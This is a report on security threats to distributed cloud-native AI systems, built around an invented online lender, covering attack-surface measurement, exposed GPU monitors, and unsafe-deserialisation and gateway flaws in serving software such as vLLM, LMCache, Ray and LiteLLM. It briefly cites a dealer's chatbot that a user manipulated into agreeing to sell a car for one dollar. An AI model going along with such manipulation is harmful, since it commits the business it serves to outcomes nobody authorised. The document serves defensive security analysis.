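# Security threats to distributed cloud-native AI systems: model drift, algorithmic bias and adversarial attacks

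## The parts of a cloud-native AI system

A cloud-native AI system is an AI application made of many small programs, each in its own sealed package. The programs run on cloud machines, and other software starts, stops and connects them. A bank may use such a system to score loan applications, and a shop may use one to run its chat assistant. The draft *CNAI Security Whitepaper*, by Guan, Kurktchiev, Patel and colleagues, treats such a system as fundamentally an application on a cloud-native platform. It therefore shares many problems with other applications on that platform, and has further problems that come from very large datasets, heavier computing and models that someone can tamper with.

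A common claim is that spreading a cloud-native AI system over many machines exposes it to model drift, algorithmic bias and adversarial attacks. Model drift is a change over time in how well, or in what way, a deployed model performs. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that falls on some groups more than on others. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately tries to make a model misbehave or to steal from it. Judging the claim requires knowing the system's parts and what passes between them.

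### Containers, services and replicas

A **container** is a running program isolated from other programs on the same machine. It starts from a container image, which the Kubernetes documentation describes as a ready-to-run package with the code and everything else the program needs, so that the program behaves the same wherever it runs. An **orchestrator** decides which machine runs each container and how containers reach one another. Kubernetes is an orchestrator, and Guan and colleagues call it the leading platform for AI. In *Cloud Native Security Whitepaper*, Krieger, Kennedy and colleagues describe the usual result as an application made of several independent, single-purpose programs that communicate through connections the orchestrator provides.

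Containers are short-lived, and when a machine fails, everything running on it is lost. Operators therefore run several copies of a program, called **replicas**, behind a **service**, which is a stable address that passes each request to one of the copies. (In practice, people also call the program behind the address a service.) Kubernetes' *Using a Service to Expose Your App* gives the example of an image-processing program with three replicas. Any of them can answer a request, and any can disappear and reappear without the caller needing to know. Replicas of a model, however, are interchangeable only if they have all loaded the same model file.

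A **tenant** is a customer or team that shares hardware or services with others. A cloud provider rents parts of one machine to unrelated companies, and within one company the fraud and marketing teams may share a cluster, a group of machines managed by one orchestrator. Containers on the same machine often share the core of its operating system too. Krieger and colleagues suggest using virtual machines to isolate untrusted programs more strongly in these shared environments.

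### How much AI runs this way

The most quoted figure on Kubernetes use in AI comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and so has an interest in reporting wide adoption. In January, CNCF (2026) reported from its annual survey that 66 per cent of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference, that is, for running trained models to get answers from them. The figure is a poor guide to the share of inference that runs on Kubernetes, because a firm with one small model on Kubernetes and ten elsewhere would count as a user. In the same survey, 44 per cent of organisations did not yet run any AI or machine-learning work on Kubernetes. In an August conference announcement, CNCF (2026) restated the figure without its original qualifications, saying that 66 per cent of organisations "using generative AI workloads"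 rely on Kubernetes. That is a larger group than those that host models themselves.

Counts of developers are a weaker guide to where AI models run. CNCF (2025), in a survey with the research firm SlashData, found that only 41 per cent of professional AI developers were cloud native, while 30 per cent used managed machine-learning platforms, which hide the machines from their users. Those platforms may also run on containers that their customers do not see. Faye (2026), in *Cloud-native developers top 21 million and lead in AI adoption*, reported from a newer survey by the same two bodies that about 75 per cent of cloud-native developers use AI in some form, against about 55 per cent of other developers. These figures cover any use of AI and do not show where the models run. Bob Killen of CNCF, whom Faye quotes, thinks the count of 21 million cloud-native developers misses many people who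 depend on cloud-native software without realising it.

### A loan application, from the customer to the answer

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented lender that makes personal loans online. Its scoring model takes an application and returns the probability that the applicant will default. The lender retrains the model every week and runs four replicas of it in each of three regions (a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). The lender also runs an assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions.

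Suppose a customer submits an application. Her browser sends it to the lender's public address, which routes it to the nearest region. A gateway at the edge of the cluster checks her login and passes the form to the application service. The form doesn't include her history, so the application service queries the **feature store**, a database of prepared model inputs (features), for items such as her missed payments over the past year. The lender also uses this store for training, hoping that each feature will mean the same thing in training and in live use.

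The application service now sends all the features to the scoring service, which passes them to one of the four replicas. Inside that replica, a **serving engine**, the program that loads a model and answers requests, runs the model and returns 0.07, a seven per cent chance of default. (Examples of serving engines are Triton and, for language models, vLLM.) A decision service approves the loan because 0.07 is below the lender's cut-off of 0.10. It writes the features, the score, the model's version and the region to a log, and the answer goes back to the customer's screen.

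A wrong value at any of these hand-overs can change the outcome even if the model is unchanged. If the feature store in one region returns two missed payments for a customer who has none, the score may come out at 0.13, and the lender will reject someone it would have accepted in another region.

The customer then asks the assistant when her money will arrive. Her question takes a different route, through an **AI gateway**, which receives model requests and forwards each one to a model. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies control traffic by address and port. Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) describes AI gateways that can also limit how many tokens (fragments of words) a caller uses, inspect the text that passes through, and store answers for reuse. The working group's proposals include gateways that attach the credentials that outside model providers require,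 so other programs don't have to hold them. The lender's gateway sends most questions to a model the lender hosts and the overflow to an outside provider.

Before the question reaches the model, the assistant searches the lender's documents in a **vector database**. The database stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The assistant adds the retrieved paragraph on payment times to the prompt, and the model answers from it.

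A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token it needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the preceding text. The serving engine stores these in a **KV cache** to avoid recomputing them at each step. When many prompts begin with the same instructions, the engine can reuse the stored results across customers. This saves a good deal of computing, but it also means one customer's traffic can affect how quickly another gets an answer.

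Replicas are also less interchangeable, because one that already holds the opening of a prompt has less work to do. Choosing a replica has therefore become a separate task. CNCF's *Kubernetes WG Serving concludes following successful advancement of AI inference support* (2026) records the adoption of an inference gateway to schedule requests.

### A week's retraining, from the log to a new model

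Each week the lender makes a new scoring model out of its own records. The work passes along this chain:

1. *Logs to data pipeline.* The logs from all three regions go to one store, where a pipeline matches each application with what became of the loan. Defaults take months to show, so the outcomes that arrive this week belong mostly to old loans.
2. *Data pipeline to feature store.* The pipeline computes the features for those loans and stores them.
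3. *Feature store to training job.* The orchestrator starts a temporary container, which reads the features, fits a model with open-source libraries and shuts down.
4. *Training job to evaluation job.* Another container tries the new model on loans that the training job never used and compares it with the model now in production.
5. *Evaluation job to model registry.* The **model registry** is a catalogue that stores each model file with its version number, its test results and a record of the data behind it.
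6. *Model registry to production.* An employee approves the new version, and the orchestrator replaces the old replicas a few at a time, one region after another.

During the replacement, two versions of the model are in use at once, and which one scores an application depends on where the customer lives and on chance. Afterwards, the new model's decisions go into the logs, and from there into the data for later models.

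Off-the-shelf software can do most of this. In August CNCF (2026) declared Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for Kubernetes, mature enough to "graduate". Kubeflow covers every stage from data processing through training to serving, and works with separate projects such as Feast, a feature store, and KServe, which serves models. The weekly schedule is plausible, though fast. In CNCF's January survey, 7 per cent of organisations deployed models daily and 47 per cent only occasionally.

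### Four properties that writers run together

The lender's system is distributed, cloud-native and multi-tenant, and much of it comes from third parties. The lender could give up any one of these four properties and more or less keep the rest, but so many systems have all four that it is easy to blame one for the effects of another.

| Property | What it means | How the lender could give it up |
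|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Several machines share the work and communicate over a network | Run every container on one large rented machine |
| Cloud-native | The programs run in containers under an orchestrator | Install the same programs directly on rented servers in the three regions |
| Multi-tenant | Customers or teams share hardware or services | Rent machines that no other customer uses, and give each team its own cluster |
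| Built from third-party parts | Outsiders supply data, models, libraries or hosted services | Write the libraries and train the assistant in-house, on the lender's own data |

The bottom row is hardly realistic. Krieger and colleagues call open-source software and third-party images necessary, and both bring in further layers of other people's code. The multi-tenant row is quite practical, since containers run as well in a company's own data centre as in a public cloud.

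Considering the properties separately gives us a test. If a threat remains when the lender moves everything on to one machine, distribution did not create it. Guan and colleagues describe how researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images, and many organisations had to retrain models built on it. The problem came from a third-party component, so a laboratory with a single computer would have had it too. Often, though, moving to one machine reduces a threat without removing it, because there are fewer channels to tap or fewer copies to keep synchronised. We then have to measure how much distribution adds to the threat, which is harder than checking whether the threat remains.

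### Attacks and faults

Security engineers usually classify harm by which of three properties it damages. **Confidentiality** means that only people entitled to information can read it. **Integrity** means that data, models and results stay free of improper changes. **Availability** means that people can use the system when they need it. At the lender, confidentiality fails when a stranger reads an applicant's income, integrity fails when someone swaps a model file without permission, and availability fails when the scoring service stops responding.

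Harm can also be classified by intent, as an **attack** if someone intends it and a **fault** if no one does. In March 2023 Samsung engineers put source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT to get help with their work, and the company lost confidentiality without an attacker being involved. Guan and colleagues pair this case with that of a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, which a user manipulated into agreeing to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. That user acted deliberately, and the output lost its integrity. Attacks and faults can both affect availability too, since a service may collapse under a flood of hostile traffic or because an engineer mistyped a memory limit.

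A fault and an attack may cause damage that looks identical, but only an attacker adapts when the lender repairs something. A test on ordinary applications has a fair chance of finding a common fault. An attacker looks for a rare application that the test left out, and tries another when the lender blocks the first. Drift and bias mostly arise as faults, although an attacker can cause either on purpose.

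### Koneru's claim

In *AI Governance Framework Adoption in Cloud-Native AI Systems* (2026), Gagan Koneru writes that cloud-native AI systems are "highly distributed in a way that poses security threats", and that this leaves them vulnerable to model drift, algorithmic bias and targeted adversarial attacks. Koneru is a cyber security manager at FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which first published the article. It appeared in January on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an organisation that promotes security in cloud computing.

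Koneru makes this claim in one sentence and gives no argument for it. He then discusses the duty of security staff to protect such systems. His main subject is a step-by-step way to adopt two sets of governance rules: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. His advice may be good even if the claim is wrong.

Koneru later observes that in large organisations datasets, models and training environments are often scattered over many platforms and teams, and that weak access control can then expose training data or let someone alter a model. This is a reason to think that distribution helps attackers. He says bias can enter through compromised training data and unverified dependencies, which he treats as supply-chain risks. Under that heading he lists external datasets, ready-made models, open-source libraries and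 managed services, but a system on one machine can also use many of these third-party parts. He returns to drift only as something to measure, by how long a team takes to detect it.

Koneru writes that distribution *leaves* cloud-native AI systems vulnerable to drift, bias and attack, which is a causal claim. AI on a single server suffers from all three as well, so supporting the claim would require comparing the lender's model in three regions with the same model on one machine. The results may well differ for drift, bias and attack.

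## Whether distribution enlarges the attack surface

Distribution seems a more obvious cause of attacks than of the other two dangers Koneru names, because a system with more parts seems to offer more places to attack. The *CNAI Security Whitepaper* attributes a larger attack surface to cloud-native design and a further increase to AI, because of the complexity of models and data and the scale of the platforms. But complex models and large datasets would also give an attacker more to work with on a single server. To see what distribution adds, we need a definition of attack surface that lets us compare distributed and single-server versions of the same system.

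### Measuring an attack surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally, for Windows. He listed the features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. When he and two colleagues scored seven versions of Windows this way, Windows Server 2003 had the smallest surface, and the scores roughly matched how susceptible each version was to the worms of the time. But the weights came from the intuition of people who knew Windows well. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) gave a definition meant to fit any software.

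To attack a system, they reason, someone must send data into it or get data out of it. An **attack surface** therefore consists of whatever makes that possible:

- *Entry and exit points* are the methods (callable pieces of a program) that receive data from outside or send data there. The method that accepts a loan application is a direct entry point. The method that later computes a score from the applicant's income is an indirect one, because outside data reaches it by way of another method.
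- *Channels* are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- *Untrusted data items* are stored data, such as files and database records, that both the system and an attacker can get at.

A system's attack surface is relative to its environment, which includes the users, the stored data and the other systems nearby. System A has a larger surface than system B if A's surface contains everything in B's and at least one thing more. Manadhata and Wing prove that if the two systems are otherwise alike and face the same attacker in the same environment, A is open to every potential attack on B and at least one more. Anything an attacker can do to B also works on A, because A has all of B's entry points, and A's extra one allows at least one sequence of events that cannot occur in B. A "potential attack" here is any sequence in which data enters or leaves the system, so even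 an honest loan application counts as one.

Some entry points are also far more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and Wing weight each by the ratio of its damage potential, *d*, to the effort, *e*, of gaining access to it. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights that a caller needs. Adding up the ratios gives three totals:

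(Σ *d*/*e* over entry and exit points, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items)

Suppose outsiders can reach two methods at the lender, which scores *d* and *e* from 1 to 10. The first method accepts applications. It runs with few privileges (*d* = 2) and anyone may call it (*e* = 1), so it contributes 2/1, or 2. The second changes the server's settings. It has full control of the machine (*d* = 10) but requires an administrator's login (*e* = 10), so it contributes 10/10, or 1, and the total is 3. If the lender adds a service whose one method has few privileges (*d* = 2) and requires the same login (*e* = 10), the total rises by 2/10, to 3.2. If an engineer instead switches off the login on the settings method, that method's ratio rises from 1 to 10 and the total from 3 to 12, even though the lender has added no service.

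The numbers are invented, and an operator who chose another scale would get different totals. Manadhata and Wing use the metric only to compare similar systems. A large surface means that an attacker can exploit any existing flaws with less effort and do more damage, but Manadhata and Wing warn that it does not imply many flaws in the code.

### Twenty-eight channels or nine

The lender's system includes the scoring service, decision service, log store, data pipeline, feature store, training job, evaluation job and model registry. If nothing restricts traffic, each of these eight parts can connect to the other seven, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible channels, counting each pair once. This is the default in Kubernetes, where containers in a cluster can reach one another until someone writes a network policy.

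A deny-by-default policy blocks all traffic except on links the operator lists. The lender's weekly cycle needs eight links, which form a loop from the scoring service to the decision service, then the log store, and eventually the model registry, which supplies the scoring service with its new model. The evaluation job needs a ninth link to read its test loans from the feature store.

| Arrangement | Network channels between the parts | What an intruder in the decision service can reach |
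|---|---|---|
| One program on one machine | 0 | The code and data of all eight parts |
| Eight services, no restrictions | 28 | The other seven services, over the network |
| Eight services, deny by default | 9 | The scoring service and the log store |

With sixteen services, the number of possible pairs would rise to 120, while the links the work requires might only double. The number of services is therefore a poor guide to the size of the attack surface unless we also know which connections the operator permits.

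Even the strict policy leaves nine channels that the single program lacks. Whether they are part of the attack surface depends on where the attacker is. Under Manadhata and Wing's definition, a link between two of the lender's own services adds to the whole system's attack surface only if something outside the system can send data over it or receive data from it. An outsider who can reach only the lender's public address has the same direct entry points in all three arrangements. The scoring code is also an indirect entry point in all three, because the applicant's income always reaches it.

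Once an attacker has broken into one part, the single program becomes the easiest to exploit, because there is no further boundary to cross. If the program is split, the attacker needs a network connection for each further step, and the policy removes most of those connections.

### From interfaces to exposure

The usual case for saying that distribution enlarges the surface goes like this:

1. Splitting a system into services creates interfaces between them.
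2. Each interface carries an assumption about who is calling.
3. Outsiders become able to reach some of the interfaces.
4. So the attack surface grows.

Splitting a system into services creates interfaces. Microsoft (2026) describes gateways, retrieval platforms, orchestration services and container runtimes as a new layer of infrastructure between users, applications, data and models. But a single large program has the same hand-overs as function calls, and all of its code runs with the same privileges. If the lender's document search and loan scoring were in one program, a flaw in the search could let an attacker read applicants' incomes and approve loans. With separate services, the lender can give the search access only to documents.

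The lender gets that benefit only if it divides privileges among the services. If every service runs under one powerful account, the lender has added new channels without reducing the old concentration of privilege. Some of the new components also concentrate privilege. An AI gateway may hold the credentials for every outside model provider, and the orchestrator can start or stop anything in the cluster.

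The assumption about callers matters because a function inside a program is usually called only by the rest of that program, whereas a service on a network may be called by anyone who can reach it. The core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI applications call outside tools, originally had no authentication, and the authorisation procedure that its designers added in March 2025 is still optional. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), the internet-scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Roughly 90 advertised a tool for running commands on the machine.

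Operators can have services verify each other instead of relying on the assumption. The *CNAI Security Whitepaper* recommends giving each container a cryptographic identity so that two services can do this before they exchange anything. It also recommends combining network policies with namespaces, which are logical divisions of a cluster, so that an intruder in one service cannot move freely to the next. The best objection to the argument from interfaces is that a distributed system can use these measures to contain a break-in that would have compromised the whole of a single program.

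However, isolation is not enough without monitoring what containers do while they run, according to the whitepaper itself. Attackers can also steal identities. NadMesh, the botnet (a network of hijacked machines) in The Hacker News' report, appeared in July and searches the internet for AI tools that teams set up quickly and are slow to protect. It steals cloud keys from the machines it breaks into, along with the tokens that services use to identify themselves to Kubernetes. Anyone who holds a service's token can act as that service, with whatever rights the operator gave it. If those rights cover the whole cluster, network policies between services will do little to contain the attacker.

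How often NadMesh succeeds is unclear. Its operator's control panel shows a count of 3,811 unique Amazon cloud keys, but other figures on the panel contradict one another. XLab, a security laboratory that analysed the botnet, saw over half of the attack traffic go to Docker and Jenkins, general tools for running containers and automating software builds. Only 0.78 per cent was aimed at running commands through MCP. So the botnet looks for AI services and steals from them, but it mostly attacks interfaces that any cloud application might have.

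Outsiders can reach an internal interface when someone misconfigures the network, but cloud companies can take over the configuration. A lender that rents a managed database no longer has to patch it or choose which ports to close, and a specialist will probably make fewer mistakes. Providers make mistakes too. In May, the security firm Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers that strangers could reach over the internet (The Hacker News, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*, 2026). These small processors control a server's power and can reinstall its operating system. About two-thirds of those found gave out data derived from their passwords before anyone had logged in. Some belonged to companies that rent out GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and still had their factory passwords. A server that runs one undivided program also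 has such a controller, so splitting the software did not create this danger.

Distribution adds interfaces. It therefore enlarges the attack surface if the operator lets attackers reach those interfaces, unless splitting the system reduces each part's privileges enough to outweigh the new channels.

### The exposed GPU monitors

Lava also counted publicly accessible copies of DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program whose interface should almost never be public. It reads a server's GPUs and publishes their temperature, memory use, workload and errors over the network for a monitoring system such as Prometheus to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that, in four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing these readings to the whole internet. The servers belonged to nearly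 300 organisations, and their readings covered more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. None of the servers required authentication, and all sent the readings unencrypted.

Anyone could see which GPUs an organisation had and how heavily they were being used. Nearly 60 per cent were idle when Lava observed them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. The counts by country are less certain than the totals. Help Net Security places 1,967 of the GPUs in China, while The Vanguard USA places 4,724 there, and Lava cautions that an IP address does not prove where a machine is located.

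About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages that a stranger could use to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs through the exporter, and AI work on the same server might slow down. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 4.8.2. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation when NVIDIA published the flaw on 28 July.

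In Manadhata and Wing's terms, each exposed exporter adds exit points and a channel that take almost no effort to use. These may result from distribution itself or from one of the three properties that usually accompany it.

Distribution partly explains why the exporter has a network interface. Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025) describes it as a tool for watching training jobs that run on many GPUs, where one slow worker can hold up the rest and cut throughput by more than 10 per cent. Logging in to hundreds of servers in turn to find the slow one is impractical, so each server publishes its readings. But the interface opens just as easily on a single machine, so moving everything on to one machine would not have closed these endpoints. The quickstart in NVIDIA's *DCGM-Exporter* starts one container on one GPU server and publishes its port. DigitalOcean's *How to Enable GPU Metrics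 on GPU Droplets with DCGM* gives a command for a single rented machine that connects the exporter directly to the machine's own network. In both cases, whether outsiders can reach the exporter depends on a firewall.

Cloud-native services also need constant monitoring because they are complex and short-lived, and a badly configured monitor can leak sensitive information, as Surana points out in *Observability Exposed*. But the exposure does not depend on containers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, lists the crash flaw as affecting the exporter on all platforms. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed that its competing GPU exporter accepted connections on every network interface by default, which could let a stranger change the GPUs' configuration. This flaw affected only copies installed directly on Debian Linux, while Docker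 and Kubernetes deployments were safe. AMD judged the practical risk much lower than the severity score of 9.2 suggested because modern data centres usually control network access strictly, but Lava's scans make that assumption hard to rely on.

Sharing hardware with other tenants had little to do with the exposure either, since anyone on the internet could access the readings. Renting the hardware contributed, because it could be unclear who should close the port. Lava found 71 public hosts running the exporter at the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had deployed all of them. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says that providers add capacity faster than they can secure it and that customers "often don't know exactly what they're inheriting or exposing".

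The third-party component is the most plausible cause, at least of the crash flaw. Lava's researchers found the debugging pages switched on in NVIDIA's unmodified container, after first assuming that careless operators had enabled them. One supplier's default had therefore reached many organisations. NVIDIA has since made the pages opt-in. However, the operators, not NVIDIA, put the servers on the open internet or failed to keep them off it, and operators do the same with software unrelated to AI. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* found the same mixture of missing authentication and open debugging pages across general monitoring tools.

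Lava's counts don't show how much distribution raised the odds of exposure. They leave out the exporters that operators kept private, so we don't know whether 2,000 exposed servers is a large or tiny share of those in use. The published totals also don't separate single machines from clusters. A fair test would compare the share of exporters open to the internet on single machines with the share in clusters.

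## Flaws in serving, routing and orchestration software

A stranger who reaches an exposed GPU monitor can mostly just see readings, but one who reaches the programs that run models and pass requests between them may be able to run code on them, because these programs also accept instructions. Many of the worst flaws in this software begin with a component that engineers wrote for a private network. The component accepts messages without checking who sent them, because every caller on that network should be part of the same system. Later someone installs it where outsiders can reach it.

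A software flaw can expose a server even when its operator follows the instructions. vLLM servers exchange control messages over a network port when they pass KV caches to one another. vLLM's developers meant this port only for private networks and let the operator specify a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that PyTorch, the library vLLM is built on, opened the port on every network interface regardless of the address specified. An outsider who reached the port could take control of the server.

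### How received bytes can run code

To send an object from its memory to another program, a program must turn the object into bytes (serialisation), and the receiver must rebuild the object from them (deserialisation). Some formats, such as JSON, can describe only data. If the lender's scoring service receives an income of 38,000 in JSON, its decoder produces a label and a number. In Pickle, a format built into Python, the bytes can also name functions for the receiver to call while it rebuilds the object. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose code for the receiver to run. **Unsafe deserialisation** means decoding bytes from an untrusted sender in a way that lets the sender do this.

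The serving engine LMDeploy checks that certain messages have the expected type only after pickle has decoded them, as VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains. Any code in a message runs during decoding, so the check comes too late to stop it.

Pickle is popular because engineers can use it to send almost any Python object without designing a message format. This is fairly safe between two processes of one program on the same machine, since anyone who can forge the messages usually controls the program already. If engineers move the processes to separate machines, the same code still works, but anyone with access to the network between them may be able to forge a message.

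### The copied code in ShadowMQ

In November 2025 the security firm Oligo described nearly identical flaws in several serving engines. It called the pattern ShadowMQ and traced it to Meta's framework for running its Llama models, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025). Meta's code received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for communication between programs, and decoded them with pickle. The ZeroMQ port was open to the network and required no login.

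Meta fixed its framework in October 2024, but the fix did not protect other projects with the same flaw. Projects that depend on a shared library can all get a fix by updating it, whereas each project that copied the code has to find and repair its own version. A file in the serving engine SGLang is marked as coming from vLLM, and Modular Max Server took the same logic from both. Oligo established direct copying in only a few cases, so some teams may have independently chosen the same convenient design.

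The design appeared repeatedly in 2026, often in components that link the parts of a divided workload. In April OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded it in a scheduler in KTransformers, another serving engine. LMDeploy's flaw, made public in August, is in a mode that lets some machines process prompts while others generate the answers. SGLang had several such flaws. In March CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure of software flaws, described one in SGLang's component for generating images and other media. In July INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) listed another, in a backup system for models whose specialised parts, called experts, run on different GPUs.

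| Software | Status of the fix |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama framework | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Old engine not fixed, but a newer engine is now the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | Fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Still unpatched in November 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes in November 2025; version 0.5.10 fixes the flaws reported in March 2026 |
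| KTransformers | Versions up to 0.5.3 affected |
| LMDeploy | Versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 affected |

Some of these flaws may have exposed few operators. The flaw described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) affects only vLLM's old engine, and only when an operator splits one model's calculations across several hosts, which the maintainers did not expect to be common. The flaw in INCIBE's entry applies only if the operator has turned on the backup feature and others can reach it over the network.

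### LMCache and the shared cache

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up serving engines such as vLLM by storing their KV caches. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the engines reach through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the security firm JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run commands on this server by sending it a single message, without logging in. The server decoded part of the message with pickle before checking the message's type. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) gives JFrog's severity score as 9.8 out of 10.

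By default, only programs on the same machine can reach the cache server. To share the cache across machines, an operator has to open the server to the network, and LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes opened it on every network interface. The official container images also ran the server as root, so an attacker's code would have had full privileges.

No fix existed on the day of disclosure. Version 0.5.6 now includes one, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written database entry of 16 October. This version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. The developers also limited their example deployments to the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. These changes do not include a login, so a machine that can reach a shared cache may still be able to send it valid messages. JFrog's advice to keep the port on a trusted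 network probably still applies.

vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws in LMCache, all in management interfaces that required no login. They received catalogue numbers on the day of JFrog's disclosure. One interface let a stranger read credentials from the server's settings, or change tenants' storage limits so that the cache discarded their data. Unlike the port with the pickle flaw, that interface was open to every network by default. The listing mentions no confirmed attacks using any of the four flaws.

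Replacing pickle would not fix every flaw of this kind. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, has an optional server that spreads the work over several machines. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that a malformed message could make this server write to memory it should not have touched. The sender needed no login and could crash the server or run code on it. VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November, two days after the developers released a fix in build b12658.

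### Ray and the developer's browser

Ray is a framework that distributes Python and machine-learning workloads across many machines. Its developers did not require a login for the job submission interface because they believed operators should run Ray only on a controlled network. In 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were submitting their own jobs to Ray clusters exposed to the internet. It named the campaign ShadowRay and reported another in 2025. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and also collected credentials.

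A later flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-62593, shows that keeping Ray on one machine is not always enough either. Website code running in a developer's browser may try to contact other programs on the same computer. Ray tried to refuse requests from browsers by checking for a piece of identifying text, but a website could get round this check in Firefox and Safari. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* explains that visiting a malicious page or loading a compromised advertisement could let an attacker run code on the developer's machine.

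The flaw became public in November 2025, and Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as actively exploited and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. The attack needed only one laptop with a browser and a local copy of Ray, even though Ray is designed to distribute work. It could also reach other Ray servers on the laptop's network.

### Why an AI gateway concentrates risk

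If the lender's assistant, fraud team and marketing team all use an outside model provider without an AI gateway, each holds its own key to the provider, and an intruder in the marketing team's program gets one key. With a gateway, none of the three needs a provider key, so the same intruder gets less. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets every key and can probably read the prompts and answers that pass through it. A flaw in the gateway is therefore much more serious than a flaw in one team's program, though the gateway may still be worthwhile because it is easier to watch than many scattered keys.

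LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had a function for testing a connection to an MCP server before saving it. The function could start a program named in the request, and LiteLLM checked only that the caller had a valid key, not that the caller was an administrator. Any user of the gateway could therefore run commands on the machine that hosted it. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, became public in April 2026. The security firm Horizon3.ai then found that another flaw, in LiteLLM's web framework Starlette, might let an attacker do the same without a key.

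CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* notes that no details of the attacks were available and that it was not confirmed whether the attackers had also used the Starlette flaw. LiteLLM 1.83.7 restricts the test function to administrators. In a separate attack in March 2026, criminals published malicious copies of LiteLLM.

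In August, Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examined attacks on exposed AI systems, including some through LiteLLM gateways. The attackers' activities included harvesting credentials, securing continued access and mining cryptocurrency.

In October the security firm Check Point described two more flaws in LiteLLM. One let any user, even one with read-only access, reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests, including the provider keys sent with them, to any server they chose. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives scores of 8.7 for the first and 5.3 for the second. The lower score seems mild for a flaw that exposes keys which, in Check Point's words,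 provide "direct, billable access to AI providers". LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixes both flaws.

Some organisations may not know they need the update. LiteLLM is a component of many other platforms and internal tools, so it can be running where nobody deliberately set up a gateway.

### Which flaws need a second machine

LiteLLM's flaws would remain even if the lender ran everything on one computer. They include missing permission checks and insecure password storage, which Check Point regards as familiar problems in business software. The concentration of keys would also remain, because it comes from using several outside providers, not from spreading the lender's own programs over several machines.

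Serving software can also leak data when it runs on a single machine. In May 2026 researchers disclosed that a malformed model file could make Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, read beyond the memory that held the file. An attacker could then obtain keys, prompts and other users' conversations, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, and Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1. Ollama's interface has no login unless the operator adds one, so a machine is exposed as soon as outsiders can reach it.

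Unsafe deserialisation can also happen without a network connection between machines. LangChain Core, a library for building applications on language models, adds a special marker to its own objects when it saves them. Until December 2025, it failed to neutralise the same marker in data from users, so the library could load that data as a working object and expose an application's secrets. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) quotes the discoverer, Yarden Porat, as saying that the most common attack route was through a language model's output, which an attacker can influence with a prompt.

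Distribution is part of the cause of the flaws in vLLM's multi-host mode, llama.cpp's work-sharing server and LMCache's shared cache, because an operator with one machine has no reason to open the ports these features use to a network. The developers could still have distributed the work safely by authenticating the sender and accepting only plain data.

### Failures caused by valid requests

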